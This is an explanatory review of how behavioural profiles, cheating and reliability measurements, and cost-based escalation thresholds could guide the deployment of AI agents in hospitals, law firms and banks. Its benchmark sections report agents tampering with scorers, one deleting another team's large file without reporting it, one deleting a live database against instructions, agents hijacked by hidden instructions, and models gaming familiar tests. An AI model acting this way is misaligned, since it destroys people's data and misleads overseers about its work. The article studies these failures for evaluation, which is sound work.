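# Trust calibration for AI agents in healthcare, law and finance: using behavioural profiles to decide on deployment

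## What trust calibration and behavioural profiles are

Trust calibration means matching how far people rely on a system to how reliable that system is for the task. The idea grew out of research on autopilots and factory controls. It now applies to AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a search engine, an e-mail account or a patient database. Suppose a vendor offers the same capable agent to a hospital, a law firm and a bank. The hospital could let the agent renew prescriptions, or have it draft renewals for a doctor to sign. The law firm could let it file a brief, or have a lawyer look up every citation first. The bank could let it approve small loans, or only sort the applications. To decide what the agent may do alone, all three need to know more than that it is capable.

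For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States in late 2025. They found that medical AI agents marketed as autonomous still work under near-total human oversight, for reasons of safety, regulation and liability. The practical question is therefore which checks a hospital could drop, and on what evidence.

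One form that evidence could take is a *behavioural profile*, a dated, multi-part record of how a particular AI system tends to behave under stated conditions. It might record how often the system is confidently wrong, gives way to a user who insists, or invents a source. A *deployment criterion* adds a threshold that the system must meet before anyone uses it, or uses it with less supervision. For example, a law firm might require no more than one invented citation in a thousand research memos, if it could measure that rate.

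### Trust, reliance and confidence

The standard account of trust in machines is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which draws on research from psychology, sociology and organisational studies. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person has something to lose. Trust influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it. Workload and people's confidence in their own skill also matter, and an operator may trust a device but lack the time to switch it on.

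Calibration, in this account, is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. People who trust a system beyond its capabilities over-rely on it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People who trust a system too little under-rely on it, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Similarly, a bank gains nothing from paying for a sound agent if its staff redo all of the agent's work. The scheme has carried over to AI with little change. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, for instance, applies it to agents that advise people under time pressure.

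Lee and See add two refinements that matter for the hospital, the law firm and the bank. *Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A manager who trusts a mediocre agent and an excellent one about equally has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A bank with high functional specificity might trust an agent to copy figures from a payslip but not to judge a borrower's explanation of a missed payment. With high temporal specificity, it would reconsider its trust after a software update. Buyers need to know more than that an agent is "good" to achieve either resolution or specificity.

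People also base their trust on different kinds of information, which Lee and See sort into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. A behavioural profile is mostly a record of performance. It is much richer than a single score, but it doesn't show how the agent works internally, which limits how much trust it can justify.

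*Confidence calibration* is the match between the confidence a system expresses and how often it is right. If an agent attaches 90% confidence to each of a hundred diagnoses, about ninety should be correct. This is a property of the system, whereas trust calibration concerns the people who use it. A hospital can have an agent whose stated confidence is accurate and doctors who still approve everything it produces. Conversely, staff who know that an agent overstates its certainty may discount its advice and end up relying on it about as much as they should.

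### Why an ability score does not settle the choice

Two agents might each handle 95 of 100 prescription renewals correctly. In the other five cases, one stops and asks a pharmacist, while the other issues the wrong dose. A test that counts only correct renewals would score both at 95%. Real tests also fail to distinguish safe failures from harmful ones. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a benchmark for web agents that gives a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details during the task.

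*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) contrasts rankings with profiles. A ranking places model A above model B, while a profile might show that A is more accurate but expresses its confidence less well, or that it is more fluent but easier to talk out of a right answer. The paper proposes a profile with eight dimensions, including resistance to suggestion and honesty about sources.

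Figures from late 2026 show how far ability and behaviour can diverge. On 1 December, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures "reward hacking", which here means cheating on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the agent, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping a limit the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

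The table lists these rates beside scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of ability tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The index scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The cheating rates come from Gray Swan, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports Gray Swan's two rates for Claude.

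| Model | Ability (index points) | Cheating (share of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 65 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | second place, between 61 and 65 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 61 | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 59 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 57 | 1.1% |

The most and least capable of these models are only eight points apart on the index, and a model's rank on it does not predict how often it cheats. Neon scores higher than Sol and cheated about seven times as often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives xAI's Grok 4.7 an Elo score of 1638 on a test of office work and Gemini 4 Carbon 1609. Under the usual Elo formula, Grok would win about 54% of head-to-head comparisons. Yet Grok cheated in 50.9% of runs in the cheating test, while by Faisal's account no Gemini 4 model went above 19.5%. The highest rate was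 62.8%, for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise, though the gap between the low scorers and Grok is too large to plausibly be explained by error. Faisal gives the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%, and the top of that range is just below Neon's 8.0%, so a buyer should not make much of the order among the low scorers.

Even low rates of cheating add up over repeated opportunities. Gray Swan argues, in remarks in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that agents have chances to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. If those chances are independent and about as tempting as those in the test, an agent that has twenty a day and cheats at 4.1% of them has a 57% probability of cheating at least once that day. At a rate of 0.8%, the probability is 15%.

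Gray Swan is an interested party. Nusca (2026), in *Gray Swan revamps red-teaming contest for AI agents*, reports that the company helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stress-test models before release, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* is a sales page for such work. Its co-founder Zico Kolter is also an OpenAI board member, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*, and OpenAI's models took the first four places. The company pays for the public tests itself, has a written conflict-of-interest policy and publishes the results in full. It keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which is sensible but also means that outsiders cannot simply rerun the test.

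Cheating is one behaviour among several, and models rank differently on different tests. Gray Swan also measures how often an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Fakti.bg lists a success rate of 2.5% for attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon and 64.7% for attacks on Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, although Kimi scored higher than Carbon on the office-work test. A law firm whose agent reads documents from the opposing side would care mainly about resistance to these attacks. An average over many qualities would mislead the firm, because Kimi's good office work would partly make up for its weakness. A *floor* prevents this by setting a minimum on one measure that good results on other measures cannot offset. The firm would reject any agent that falls for hidden instructions more often than its floor allows, even if the agent drafts well.

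### Judging the measurement itself

A threshold is useful only if the measurement behind it is sound, and psychologists have long-standing terms for judging this. *Measurement reliability* is whether repeating a test gives the same result. If an agent invents two citations in a hundred on Monday and fifteen on Tuesday, with nothing changed, the test has low measurement reliability. Tests of human dispositions are far from perfectly reliable. Lee and See report that a well-known questionnaire on how readily people trust others had a test-retest reliability of 0.56 over seven months, where 1 would mean that everybody kept the same relative standing. *Agent reliability* is whether an agent does its task consistently and stays within its limits, which is separate from measurement reliability because a very repeatable test can show that an agent is erratic.

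*Validity* is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures and predicts the behaviour that matters in use. A test of caution is valid if agents that score well are also cautious on the ward. A test can easily give consistent results without being valid. For example, a thermometer that always reads one degree low will show 37.0 three times running for a patient whose temperature is 38.0. Anyone can detect that error by putting the thermometer in melting ice, which is at 0°C. A behavioural test can also rank agents in the same order each time while measuring the wrong thing, but there is no comparable reference point for an agent's tendency to give way under pressure. To find the fault, an evaluator has to compare the scores with how the agents behave in real work.

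Cheating can make an evaluation invalid. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that cheats may appear to have solved a hard task when it has only exploited a flaw in the task's design, so its ability score may partly reflect misbehaviour.

*Measurement invariance* means that a test measures the same thing across models, languages, framings and settings, so that scores can be compared. If evaluators translate an English test of resistance to pressure into Polish and an agent does worse, they can't tell without invariance whether the agent is more pliable in Polish or just reads Polish less well. Settings alone can shift a result. On one visual reasoning test, Artificial Analysis scored Gemini 4 Neon at 33.4% with the model's effort level on "high" and at 28.0%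 on the level above. This is why the definition of a profile includes the stated conditions.

Evaluators usually group their tests into a *probe battery*, a set of tasks designed to bring out particular tendencies, such as twenty conversations in which a user insists on a wrong diagnosis. A *perturbation test* changes details of an input that should not affect the right answer and records whether the output changes. For example, an evaluator might swap a patient's name or add a typing error, then check whether the recommended dose changes.

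*Escalation* means that an agent hands a case to a human instead of deciding it, as when it passes a prescription renewal to a pharmacist because the patient's kidney results are missing. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research in which high-performing medical models frequently failed to refer uncertain cases to a clinician. *Drift* is a change over time in a deployed system's behaviour or in the conditions under which it works. For example, a bank's agent might refer doubtful loans to staff in January but approve them in June after an update. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which 83% of evaluations of AI agents examined technical correctness but only 5% examined behaviour over time.

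A hospital, law firm or bank with an agent's behavioural profile therefore has four questions to ask before letting the agent work alone.

- Is the measurement repeatable? An interval of 1.2% to 7.8% leaves room for a quite acceptable agent and a rather poor one.
- Does it predict conduct in use? An agent that leaves a test's scoring program alone may or may not leave a patient's record alone.
- Does it survive irrelevant changes of input? A good result that depends on one wording of the question will not last a morning in a busy clinic.
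- How long does it hold? Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%, while Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn.

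## The Machine Mindprint: a proposal for turning profiles into deployment decisions

*Machine Psychometrics*, published by Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin in May 2026, also proposes a way to turn a behavioural profile into a decision about what an agent may do. Both work at the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI. They call the profile a *Machine Mindprint*, though they take no position on whether an AI system has a mind. A Mindprint covers one version of a system in one domain and gives a margin of error for each score. It records tendencies, so a single invented citation matters less than how often the agent invents one when it has little evidence. They treat what a system says about itself as further output to check against its behaviour.

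### The eight dimensions

The table gives the dimensions, each with an example of a probe that fits the authors' description.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches accuracy, and whether the agent holds back when evidence runs out | Mix answerable and unanswerable questions, ask for a confidence figure each time, and compare the figures with the results |
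| Source integrity | Whether the agent separates what the user supplied, what it looked up, what it inferred and what it made up | Remove a page from a contract, then ask what the contract provides on the missing point |
| Suggestibility resistance | Whether a right answer survives pressure | Have a user who claims to be a senior consultant reject a correct dose three times |
| Context stability | Whether the agent keeps to earlier facts and limits, and describes its own abilities accurately | Set a spending limit early in a long task and request a purchase above it much later |
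| Expressive alignment | Whether the agent's tone suits the situation without misleading or manipulating anyone | Write as a lonely patient who asks whether the agent cares about them |
| Tool integrity | Whether the agent picks the right tool, uses it properly and reports what came back | Make a drug-interaction database return an error, then see whether the agent claims to have checked |
| Drift monitoring | Whether the other scores hold over time | Repeat all the tests after a software update |
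| Distributional grounding | Whether the word statistics of a text resemble those of well-founded text | Score the names in a research note by how rare they are in ordinary writing |

The Machine Mindprint analyses confident errors using signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart (sensitivity) from how readily they say yes (criterion). Suppose two legal agents each invent a citation in five memos out of a hundred. The first can't tell a real case from a plausible fake. The second usually can, but it answers even when the evidence is poor. A stricter rule about when to answer would help the second agent and do little for the first, so a buyer needs to know which fault an agent has.

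Distributional grounding is based on a method from *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026). In ordinary writing, a few words are very common, and frequency falls predictably with rank. The method compares a word's frequency rank in a passage with its rank in a large snapshot of Wikipedia. For example, "phosphorylation" ranks about 45,000th in Wikipedia, so if it ranks third in a short paragraph, the gap is log₂(45,000/3), or nearly 14 bits. A gap this large may indicate an invented name, or only that the paragraph is about a specialist subject such as biochemistry.

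The signal is weak. On errors that human readers had marked in news summaries, the method scored 0.585, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of faulty passages from sound ones. It scored 0.646 on names that did not appear in the source article, but did no better than chance on faulty reasoning in ordinary vocabulary, so it would miss a wrong diagnosis written in normal medical language. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin recommend the method only as a quick first sort. It takes a fraction of a millisecond per passage, while they estimate that stronger methods, which score around 0.75, take 20 seconds or more.

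The same statistics may be more useful for telling models apart. Each of the six models in the study had its own signature, and the differences between models were more than ten times the noise. A bank could therefore check whether a vendor had switched to a cheaper model without saying so. The bank would need to use the same prompts each time, because the subject of a text shifts the curve more than the choice of model does.

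### The Trust Protocol

The *Trust Protocol* is the procedure for getting from tests to a decision. It starts with at least six families of probes, covering confidence calibration, sources, pressure from users, perturbation, emotional expression and the domain in which the agent will work. Tool integrity has no family of its own, which is odd for agents that act through tools, although the paper does describe what a tool probe should cover.

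Evaluators then perturb the probes, for example by rewording a question, reordering the evidence, adding urgency or relabelling an anonymous source as an expert. The proposal relies mainly on these perturbations because fixed tests become less reliable over time. Developers can train on them, and a capable model may recognise a familiar test and give the answers that evaluators want. Preparing for every variation is much harder.

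The next step is repetition, across rewordings, random seeds and tool set-ups, which gives each score its margin of error. To combine results from easy and hard probes, the authors suggest item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. In its two-parameter form, the probability that an agent handles a probe correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

where θ is the agent's level on the trait, b is the difficulty of the probe, and a is how sharply the probe separates strong agents from weak ones. An agent one unit above a probe's difficulty passes it 73% of the time if a is 1, and 95% of the time if a is 3. In a test of suggestibility, a mild objection from a user would have a low b, and an hour of insistence from a supposed professor a high one. Two agents that took different sets of probes and passed the same share can then receive different levels.

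In The Machine Mindprint, evaluators interpret the scores according to the domain. For healthcare, the paper stresses confidence calibration, holding back when evidence is insufficient, and escalation to a clinician. It also calls for testing whether a patient's fear or a consultant's rank can lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. For law, its main concern is subtle distortion, such as misstating what a court held, confusing jurisdictions or dropping a limiting clause from a summary, so it emphasises citations, omissions and tracing each claim to a document. For finance, where text can trigger a trade or a payment, it adds fresh data, control over transactions and an audit trail.

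Some of these choices are debatable. Only the finance list includes distributional checks, which cannot detect a fluent but mistaken analysis, one of the main dangers the authors see in that field. The healthcare and finance lists both include tool integrity and drift monitoring, but the law list includes neither, though an agent that searches a case database needs both.

The outcome is a decision to approve, supervise, restrict or decline. A hospital might approve an agent for appointment reminders, supervise its prescription renewals by having a doctor sign each one, restrict it to a few low-risk drugs, or decline to use it for triage. Verdicts on the same agent are expected to differ by task. The proposal gives the example of a system that is acceptable for brainstorming, marginal for reviewing scientific literature and unacceptable for unsupervised triage. Testing continues after approval,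 and a change in the scores reopens the decision.

### Checking each output, and dating the profile

An agent with a good profile still makes mistakes. If it gets 2% of renewals wrong and handles a thousand a day, the hospital can expect about twenty errors a day, but the profile can't show which renewals they are. The proposal therefore adds a *Trust Engine*, software that checks each output before it takes effect. It would check whether the sources support the answer, whether rewording the request changes it, and whether the agent's account matches what its tools returned. It could then let the action proceed, fetch more evidence, escalate to a person or block a transaction, and it would log the evidence behind that choice.

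This differs from the security checks that payment systems already run. Those checks can establish an agent's identity and its permission to spend money, but not whether the analysis behind a purchase is sound.

Each Mindprint also carries a *Validity Passport*, a record of the conditions under which the scores hold. It lists the model version, the agent's tools, memory and instructions, the domain, the probe battery version, and the scores with their margins of error. It also gives the population the profile is valid for, any drift since the last test, and an expiry date. If a vendor had tested an agent without access to patient records, a hospital planning to install it with that access could see from the Passport that the scores did not cover its system.

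The authors give no method for choosing the expiry date. A date alone would be a weak safeguard because, as they point out, behaviour can change while the product's name stays the same. A new model version, tool or set of instructions should invalidate a profile even before its expiry date.

### From the cost of an error to a threshold

*Machine Psychometrics* ties the point at which an agent should stop answering to the consequences of a mistake, but only in words. The link is easy to derive. Let a wrong answer cost C_w and an escalation cost C_e, mostly in staff time, and let p be the probability that the agent's answer is right. Answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_w. Escalating costs C_e, whether or not it turns out to have been necessary. Answering is cheaper when

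(1 − p) × C_w < C_e, which means p > 1 − C_e / C_w.

If a wrong dose is 50 times as bad as a needless call to the pharmacist, the agent should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − 1/50, or 98%. If a misrouted appointment request is 5 times as bad as a needless question to the receptionist, the threshold is 80%.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) traces the idea to a rule that Chow published in 1970, which lets a program that sorts items into classes decline to decide. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes putting the same trade-off into test instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above t. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. A wrong answer then scores ten points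 below a right one, while "I don't know" scores one point below, which corresponds to treating an error as ten times as bad as an escalation.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the threshold for AI agents and proves that no other has a lower expected cost, provided that the agent's confidence is calibrated. Agents are often miscalibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of models from six laboratories, OpenAI's model stated about 98% confidence in its most confident answers and was right about 82% of the time. If the pharmacy agent were like this, it would trust its 98% confidence and answer, at an expected cost of 0.18 × 50, or nine times the cost of an escalation. The same overconfidence would be tolerable for the appointment request, where the expected cost would be 0.18 × 5, or 0.9 times the cost of an escalation, so answering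 would still be better than escalating.

A buyer can't infer good calibration from high ability or a recent release date. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which covers 15 models and 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Averages can also hide poor calibration. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini that it estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the true 78%. But in individual conditions, its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on loan applications to 27 points too high on spotting abusive comments. A single overall calibration score would have shown almost no error, which supports their insistence that a Mindprint apply to a single domain.

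Agents also differ in how cautious they are by default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals, along with the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for each type of case, and recorded whether each model acted or escalated. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two models were so cautious that the estimate exceeded 100%. When the researchers stated that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, GPT-5-mini's share of cost-saving choices rose from 65% to 76%. It reached 87% when they also let the model reason for longer.

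Training worked even better. A small model that the researchers trained to do the cost calculation made almost no mistakes when it was given the accuracy figure, even on a type of task it had not seen in training. When it was not given the figure, it made one up, usually too high, and its share of right choices fell to about 84%. The rule is simple arithmetic, so the hard part for an agent is estimating its own chance of being right.

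The derivation assumes the human reviewer is never wrong. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, corrects for this. If a reviewed case is still wrong with probability r, the threshold falls to 1 − r − C_e/C_w. With an r of 5%, the pharmacy agent's threshold drops from 98% to 93%, because escalation prevents fewer errors. Under Lonkar's scheme, if no threshold keeps both the errors and the reviewers' workload within preset limits, the system doesn't qualify to work alone.

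### Weighted averages and floors

These thresholds apply to single answers. A law firm must also decide whether to use an agent at all, which requires combining several scores. *Machine Psychometrics* rejects a single universal trust score and gives each domain its own weights, but it doesn't explain how the weights lead to a verdict. The obvious method is a weighted average. The table uses invented scores for five of the dimensions and weights that a law firm might choose. Each score is the percentage of probes that the agent handled well.

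| Dimension (invented weights and scores) | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source integrity | 30% | 45 | 82 |
| Calibration | 25% | 95 | 78 |
| Suggestibility resistance | 20% | 96 | 80 |
| Context stability | 15% | 97 | 79 |
| Expressive alignment | 10% | 98 | 76 |
| Weighted average | | 80.8 | 79.6 |

With a pass mark of 80, the firm would choose Agent A, which mishandles sources in 55 of 100 probes, and reject Agent B, which has no serious weakness. A's excellent tone wouldn't help if a judge checked its citations. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the same point about legal work, where a high score for quantitative skill doesn't compensate for a citation that can't be traced.

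Giving source integrity more weight would correct the ranking of these two agents, but Lonkar proves that under any set of weights, an agent that is worse on the critical dimension can still have a higher average than one that is better on it. For example, if that dimension carries 30% of the weight, an agent that fails it completely and is perfect elsewhere scores 70, which beats an agent that scores 65 on everything.

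A floor solves the problem directly. If the firm requires at least 75 on source integrity and an average of at least 75, it rejects A and accepts B. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes a gentler correction, a weighted geometric mean, which low scores pull down more sharply than an ordinary average. On the invented numbers this puts B ahead, by 79.5 to 76.6. But A would still clear a pass mark of 75, which is why the proposal also needs its separate rules for blocking an agent's release. AgentPex, an agent evaluation tool described in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), caps the average at the lowest score on any critical test. If source integrity counted as critical, A would get 45.

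A floor must also allow for luck in the sample, because an agent that made no errors in a test may still make some in use. For example, a law firm might accept at most one invented citation per thousand memos. By Lonkar's calculation, it would need about 2,995 test memos without a single invention to be 95% confident that the agent meets that standard, since 0.999 to the power of 2,995 is just under 0.05. This assumes that the memos are independent. If many concern the same client or follow the same template, the firm needs more.

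### Gaps in the proposal and the authors' warnings

*Machine Psychometrics* contains no profile of a real system, so it can't show whether the scores would be repeatable or whether the eight dimensions are separate. For example, an agent that invents sources will often be confidently wrong, and might lose marks on two dimensions for one fault. The paper cites evidence that models' answers to personality questionnaires can diverge from their behaviour, and therefore relies on behavioural probes, but it doesn't show that these probes predict conduct at work. It also sets no numerical thresholds, so two hospitals could follow the Protocol faithfully, obtain identical scores and reach opposite decisions. The paper describes the scheme as a first generation, which other laboratories are expected to test and revise.

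Drift monitoring is a procedure that the agent's owner carries out, so it does not belong in a list of traits. A newly released agent also has no history to score. The paper's glossary comes closer to a usable measure by defining the item as the direction, rate and size of change in the other dimensions. These changes would be clearer as a history beside each score, and the Validity Passport already has a place for them.

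*The Machine Mindprint* warns that vendors could turn Mindprints into marketing, and that buyers could read them as personality labels or another league table. It says a Mindprint is misleading without the conditions under which the agent was tested, because an agent that resists flattery in short factual exchanges may give way in a long, emotional one. It also warns that institutions may let the scores replace their own judgement, and insists that a person must still answer for each decision.

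## Measuring how consistently an agent behaves: the agent reliability study of February 2026

Three months before the Machine Mindprint proposal appeared, six researchers at Princeton University published something close to a set of behavioural profiles. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) scored real agents on twelve measures of behaviour and found that about two years of large gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

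The study borrows its approach from aviation, nuclear power and car-making, where engineers ask whether a system behaves the same way each time, copes with bad conditions, fails in foreseeable ways and limits the damage. Regulators in these fields do not certify a system on its average performance. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and the US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways in which a reactor could fail. AI benchmarks usually report only the share of tasks that an agent solved in a single run. That figure would not have revealed the risk that Replit's coding agent would delete a live database against instructions, which is one of the incidents the paper cites.

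Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate this probability for AI agents. People disagree about whether an agent has failed when it reaches the right result by an unsafe route, users can ask an agent for almost anything, and the software around it keeps changing. The twelve measures are a stopgap, and a hospital can't use them to estimate how many doses will be wrong per thousand prescription renewals.

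### The four dimensions and their metrics

All the metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

*Consistency* is whether an agent does the same thing when it gets the same task under the same conditions. Evaluators run each task several times and record p, the share of runs that succeed. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

A task that the agent solves in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The preprint used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, four readers spotted the mistake and the final version corrects it. With only five runs, a task that the agent really solves half the time will score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because short series often come out lopsided by chance.

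Two further metrics compare the actions an agent takes in different runs. One compares how often the agent used each type of action, and equals 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far two frequency distributions differ. The other compares the order of the actions. It is calculated by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. Suppose an agent looks up a patient, checks the kidney results and then renews the prescription. In a second run, it dangerously renews the prescription before doing the other two steps. The two runs score 1 on frequency but only 0.33 on order. A fourth metric measures how much cost and running time vary between runs.

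*Robustness* is whether performance holds up when conditions change. It equals

accuracy under the changed conditions / normal accuracy

with a cap at 1. The study applies this ratio to faults in the agent's tools, to changes in data formats and to rewording of the task. If an agent gets 80% of tasks right as originally worded and 68% after rewording, its score is 0.85. Because the ratio compares averages, it can miss a lot. An agent that loses ten tasks through rewording and gains ten others scores a perfect 1, although the result changed in twenty cases.

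*Predictability* is how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. The *calibration* metric is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. *Discrimination* is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent can score well on calibration but poorly on discrimination. For example, a pharmacy agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which renewals to escalate. The third metric, based on the Brier score, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

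*Safety* has a narrow meaning here, namely how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the violations are. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Harm severity takes the worst violation in each offending task, weights it at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, averages the weights and subtracts the result from 1. The combined score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight of those violations)

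Rabanser and colleagues average the other three dimensions into an overall score but treat safety separately as a hard constraint, much like a minimum score. The combined safety score can still hide rare grave violations, because an agent that commits one in 2% of tasks scores 0.98, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 8%. A bank would do better to set a limit on grave violations alone.

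### The experiment

The final version, which the team presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models.

| Developer | Models and release dates |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), GPT-4o mini (July 2024), o1 (December 2024), GPT-5.2 with and without extended reasoning (December 2025), GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
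| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) |

The team used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works on an airline's customer service desk, where it talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

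Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off randomness in the model's choice of words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as hardware rounding and server load. GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. The researchers also changed date formats and data field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o then checked the transcript for violations.

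In the fault test, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a time-out. In the published pseudocode, however, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would therefore end in an error that the agent had to handle. This may help explain why 12 of the 15 agents scored 0.95 or more for fault robustness.

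### Ability rose faster than agent reliability

The table shows six of the 15 agents, with the tracker's figures for both benchmarks together. The tracker's average scores for robustness and consistency include all their component metrics.

| Accuracy | Overall score | Consistency | Robustness | Predictability | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
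| 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Ability and the overall score are strongly correlated across all 15 agents, at about 0.92, or 0.76 on GAIA alone. Most of the rise in the score with ability comes from predictability, and some of that is an artefact of the Brier score. An agent that always reports 90% confidence scores 0.59 if it is right half the time and 0.83 if it is right 80% of the time, even though it is no better at telling which of its answers are wrong. Consistency hardly changes with ability, and the agents with 16.7% and 71.1% accuracy both score 0.72 on it.

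Princeton reports that the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although they were noticeably more accurate. Their reliability improved slightly on τ-bench. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task. From run to run, agents were more consistent in which actions they took and how often (scores of 0.77 to 0.90) than in the order they took them (0.58 to 0.78). Scores differed more between agents for rewording, where they ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, than for format changes.

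For a hospital that plans to rely on escalation, the discrimination figures matter most. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, so its confidence barely indicated which of its answers were wrong. On τ-bench, for most agents, setting aside the tasks they were least confident about improved accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A cost-based confidence threshold can't work for an agent whose confidence is so weakly related to its errors, however carefully the hospital estimates the costs.

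Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which would be a serious error at a bank. The severity scores for GAIA deserve little weight, because every agent on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA scores exactly 0.50 or 1.00, which suggests that each score is based on very few violations.

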